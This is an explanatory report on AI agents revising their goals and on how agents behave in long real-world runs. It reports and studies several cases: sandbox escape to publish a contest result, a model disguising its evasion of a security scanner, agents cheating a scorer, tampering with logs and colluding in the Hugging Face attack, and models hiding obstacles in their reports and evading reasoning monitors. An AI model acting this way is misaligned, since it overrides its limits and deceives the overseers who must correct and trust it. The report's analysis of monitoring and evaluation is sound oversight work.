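Even with an error rate of 1%, an agent that makes 100 revisions is more likely than not to make at least one unsound revision. For a 90% chance that all 100 are sound, each would need to have about a 99.9% chance of being sound. The agent would also have about a 90% chance of ending up with no unsound revisions if it kept its 1% error rate but detected and undid nine in ten of its unsound revisions without reversing any good ones.

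Assuming that errors are independent may be too optimistic or too pessimistic. One bad rule can lead to others, as when an agent judges later changes by a standard it has already damaged. But errors may also cluster in a few confusing situations, which would make a long run without errors more likely than the calculation suggests. An unsound revision may also be minor. For example, choosing a slower corridor does less harm than deciding that approval is unnecessary.

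### Mistakes that have no answer key

All of these studies could count errors because the researchers knew the right answers or what the game rewarded. A satisfiability puzzle has conditions to check, the coin is in a particular room, and each of Lee's authors has a known age. When an agent changes its goals, whether researchers have a similar standard for finding errors depends on what has changed.

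A poor subgoal can be an ordinary planning error. If a robot takes the ramp to save time but arrives later than it would have by lift, the choice was wrong by the robot's existing goal of fast delivery. An error in goal inference can also be checked, because the owner may know what they meant by "urgent". This is harder if the owner never thought about the case or would give different answers on different days.

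When an agent replaces its goal, the change may be a mistake by its old standards but not by its new ones. A robot that had come to value a full battery instead of delivering parcels would find nothing to correct as the parcels piled up, however carefully it checked its work. Better self-correction could even help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

Designers can write an answer key in advance that lists which goal an agent should hold in each test case. An experimenter could then start some agents with the right goal and others with a wrong one, and give them all a neutral request to reconsider. Zhang's two rates, applied to goals, would be how often the agents repaired a wrong goal and how often they abandoned a right one. Other copies would receive the same request along with a relevant fact, such as a note from the owner cancelling noon deliveries. A reliable agent should respond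 much more to the note than to the request alone, although the score would still depend on the designers choosing the right goals.

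## Observation of agents in long-running and real use

Outside the laboratory, agents mostly do tasks that have no prewritten correct answers. Evidence about this work comes from measurements of which tasks agents can complete, developers' internal records, and incident investigations.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how much agents can do unaided comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long a human expert takes to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time. METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve, such a curve can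 take the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

With an invented horizon of 12 hours and a steepness of 0.8, the chance of success is about 81% on a 2-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 25% on a 48-hour task.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the agent's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

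The estimates have become less certain as models have improved. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can bracket a model's ability only if some of its tasks are too hard for the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

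In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
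| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The table also shows that measured ability depends on the agent's intended goal. A run that tricks the test counts as a success if that goal is to get a passing score, but not if it is to complete the task.

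On 20 November 2026, METR released a new measurement with longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a goal is still worth pursuing is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

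Agents also seem to perform worse on a company's own work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The estimate is about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 at OpenAI. On METR's chart, the equivalent figure for Claude Mythos Preview is four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist who knows it may be up to ten times faster. However, Naam calculates that the gap is more than tenfold.

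Lee also notes that real goals may evolve as people work on a project, whereas METR's tasks state the goal at the start. A long time horizon is therefore evidence that an agent can pursue a fixed goal, but provides little evidence about whether it could change one well.

### Who chooses the goals in AI research

AI companies use their own agents heavily for research, so their records are a good place to look for agents that choose their own goals. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring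 training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A Russian news report on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that the agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. This is possible because more than two thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training specialists had developed ideas jointly with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

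In that arrangement an agent can propose a direction, but the direction becomes a project goal only when a person adopts it. The agents' own choices are goal selection, such as deciding which bug to look at next. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI's estimates of its own work, and the company warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic found that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of its AI research that it measured, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess, which Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance caused about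 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Even if that figure is right, it describes the speed of research, and agents could greatly speed up research while people still chose every goal.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which agents pursued the single goal of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR let six models work on it independently, starting from an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1%.

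GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress too, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. If either agent had been choosing its own direction based on those results, it would have kept a subgoal that led nowhere. Contributors to the contest told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so dropping subgoals is a large part of such work. In this contest, people can tell which subgoals to drop by timing the results.

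### An agent that worked around its barriers

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses the same contest in its account of an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a way out after about an hour and made the submission.

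The model may have chosen GitHub because it misread two conflicting instructions. That can't explain the hour of work that followed, because the sandbox gave the model a further sign that it lacked permission. The model didn't need a new goal either, since the contest defined publishing the result as part of the task. Most likely, it pursued a given goal past its limits. Earlier models may have stayed inside the sandbox only because they lacked persistence or skill.

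OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed within bounds for longer. To find out how much forgetting contributed, an experimenter could repeat the instruction about Slack when the sandbox blocks the model. A model that had forgotten the instruction should then stop, while one that gave it too little weight would probably carry on.

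In a second case, a model working on a problem noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing, and explained in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. It had recognised the limit, so forgetting doesn't explain what it did. It was still working on the assigned problem, but by a standard of success that didn't include how it got the answer.

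OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something forbidden. When it then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began to explore other machines, including some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. This case is the hardest to classify because the model may have been looking for the missing resource or may have lost track of its task.

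OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, but it relies on its monitoring to find such failures and could not have reported any that the monitoring missed. Correcting an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

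### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned about the agents in six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

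In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the test's scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents were in separate sandboxes but communicated through an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

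That motive, a curiosity about scorers that no one had assigned, need not be a new goal, because an agent that wants a high score has good reason to study the scorer. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so.

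This seems right about the agents' means but too generous about their goal. Agents that already had a general cheat, and were looking for ways to make it count toward their score, had stopped trying to solve the exercises as the designers intended. They were pursuing the scorer's acceptance instead. The two goals normally require the same actions, like reaching the coin and running to the right in CoinRun, but they required different actions once cheating was possible. An experimenter could test for curiosity by giving some agents a complete description of the scorer and telling them that nobody would record their results. Agents that wanted only a good score would then have no reason to investigate further.

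A weaker explanation, at least for the group as a whole, is that the agents misread their limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, quotes an agent that decided not to participate because it had worked out that another agent was probably uploading harmful datasets, which it called malicious. An agent with that information could therefore see that the activity was wrong, though other agents may have known less.

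The 1,200 agents read each other's messages, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds, and the whole episode may be closer to a single observation than to 1,200. The fact that 700 of them joined the attack therefore doesn't show that any one agent has a 58% chance of joining such an attack. The agents' records are also imperfect evidence of their motives. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

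The investigators were more independent than a company reporting on itself, but not completely independent. OpenAI defined the period under investigation and could redact the report, although the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Six days was also a short time to find a cause, as METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Until someone has traced the behaviour back to training, it remains possible that the agents learned to value scores during training, or that the message board made an ordinary tendency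 much stronger.

### From incidents to rates

An incident shows that a failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens requires the number of runs and the share of failures that monitoring catches, which developers seldom publish. Suppose a developer finds 12 serious incidents in 10,000 runs. If its monitoring catches 80% of such incidents, about 15 occurred, a rate of 0.15%. If it catches 10%, about 120 occurred, a rate of 1.2%.

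A test based on an incident can measure how often a behaviour occurs, but only under the test's conditions. After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement on the developer's own test, but the true rate may not be zero. A model that oversteps in 3% of cases would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent trials without overstepping.

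A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra between these two models, in October 2026. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed the report that the company had shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The model may have misread its limits, ignored them or pursued a goal of its own, and outsiders would need the test records to tell which.

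OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a precautionary pause in September in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which the company says put it at a competitive disadvantage. Competition also gives developers a reason to report their failures favourably, which makes outside evaluation more valuable. But outside evaluators often work under restrictions. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR (2026) also gave Anthropic a chance to edit its summary on Claude Opus 5.5. That evaluation covered the model's capabilities and did not attempt to assess its alignment.

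METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt. The incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and since OpenAI had caught these, METR thought it would probably catch something worse. METR may worry more if later models misbehave less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Developers could begin to tell whether agents are keeping to their goals better or hiding violations better by planting known violations in the records of long runs and publishing how many their monitors find. This would be harder with agents that can edit their controller files, like those in SEABench, because later runs could follow a workaround stored there without any visible decision to break a rule.
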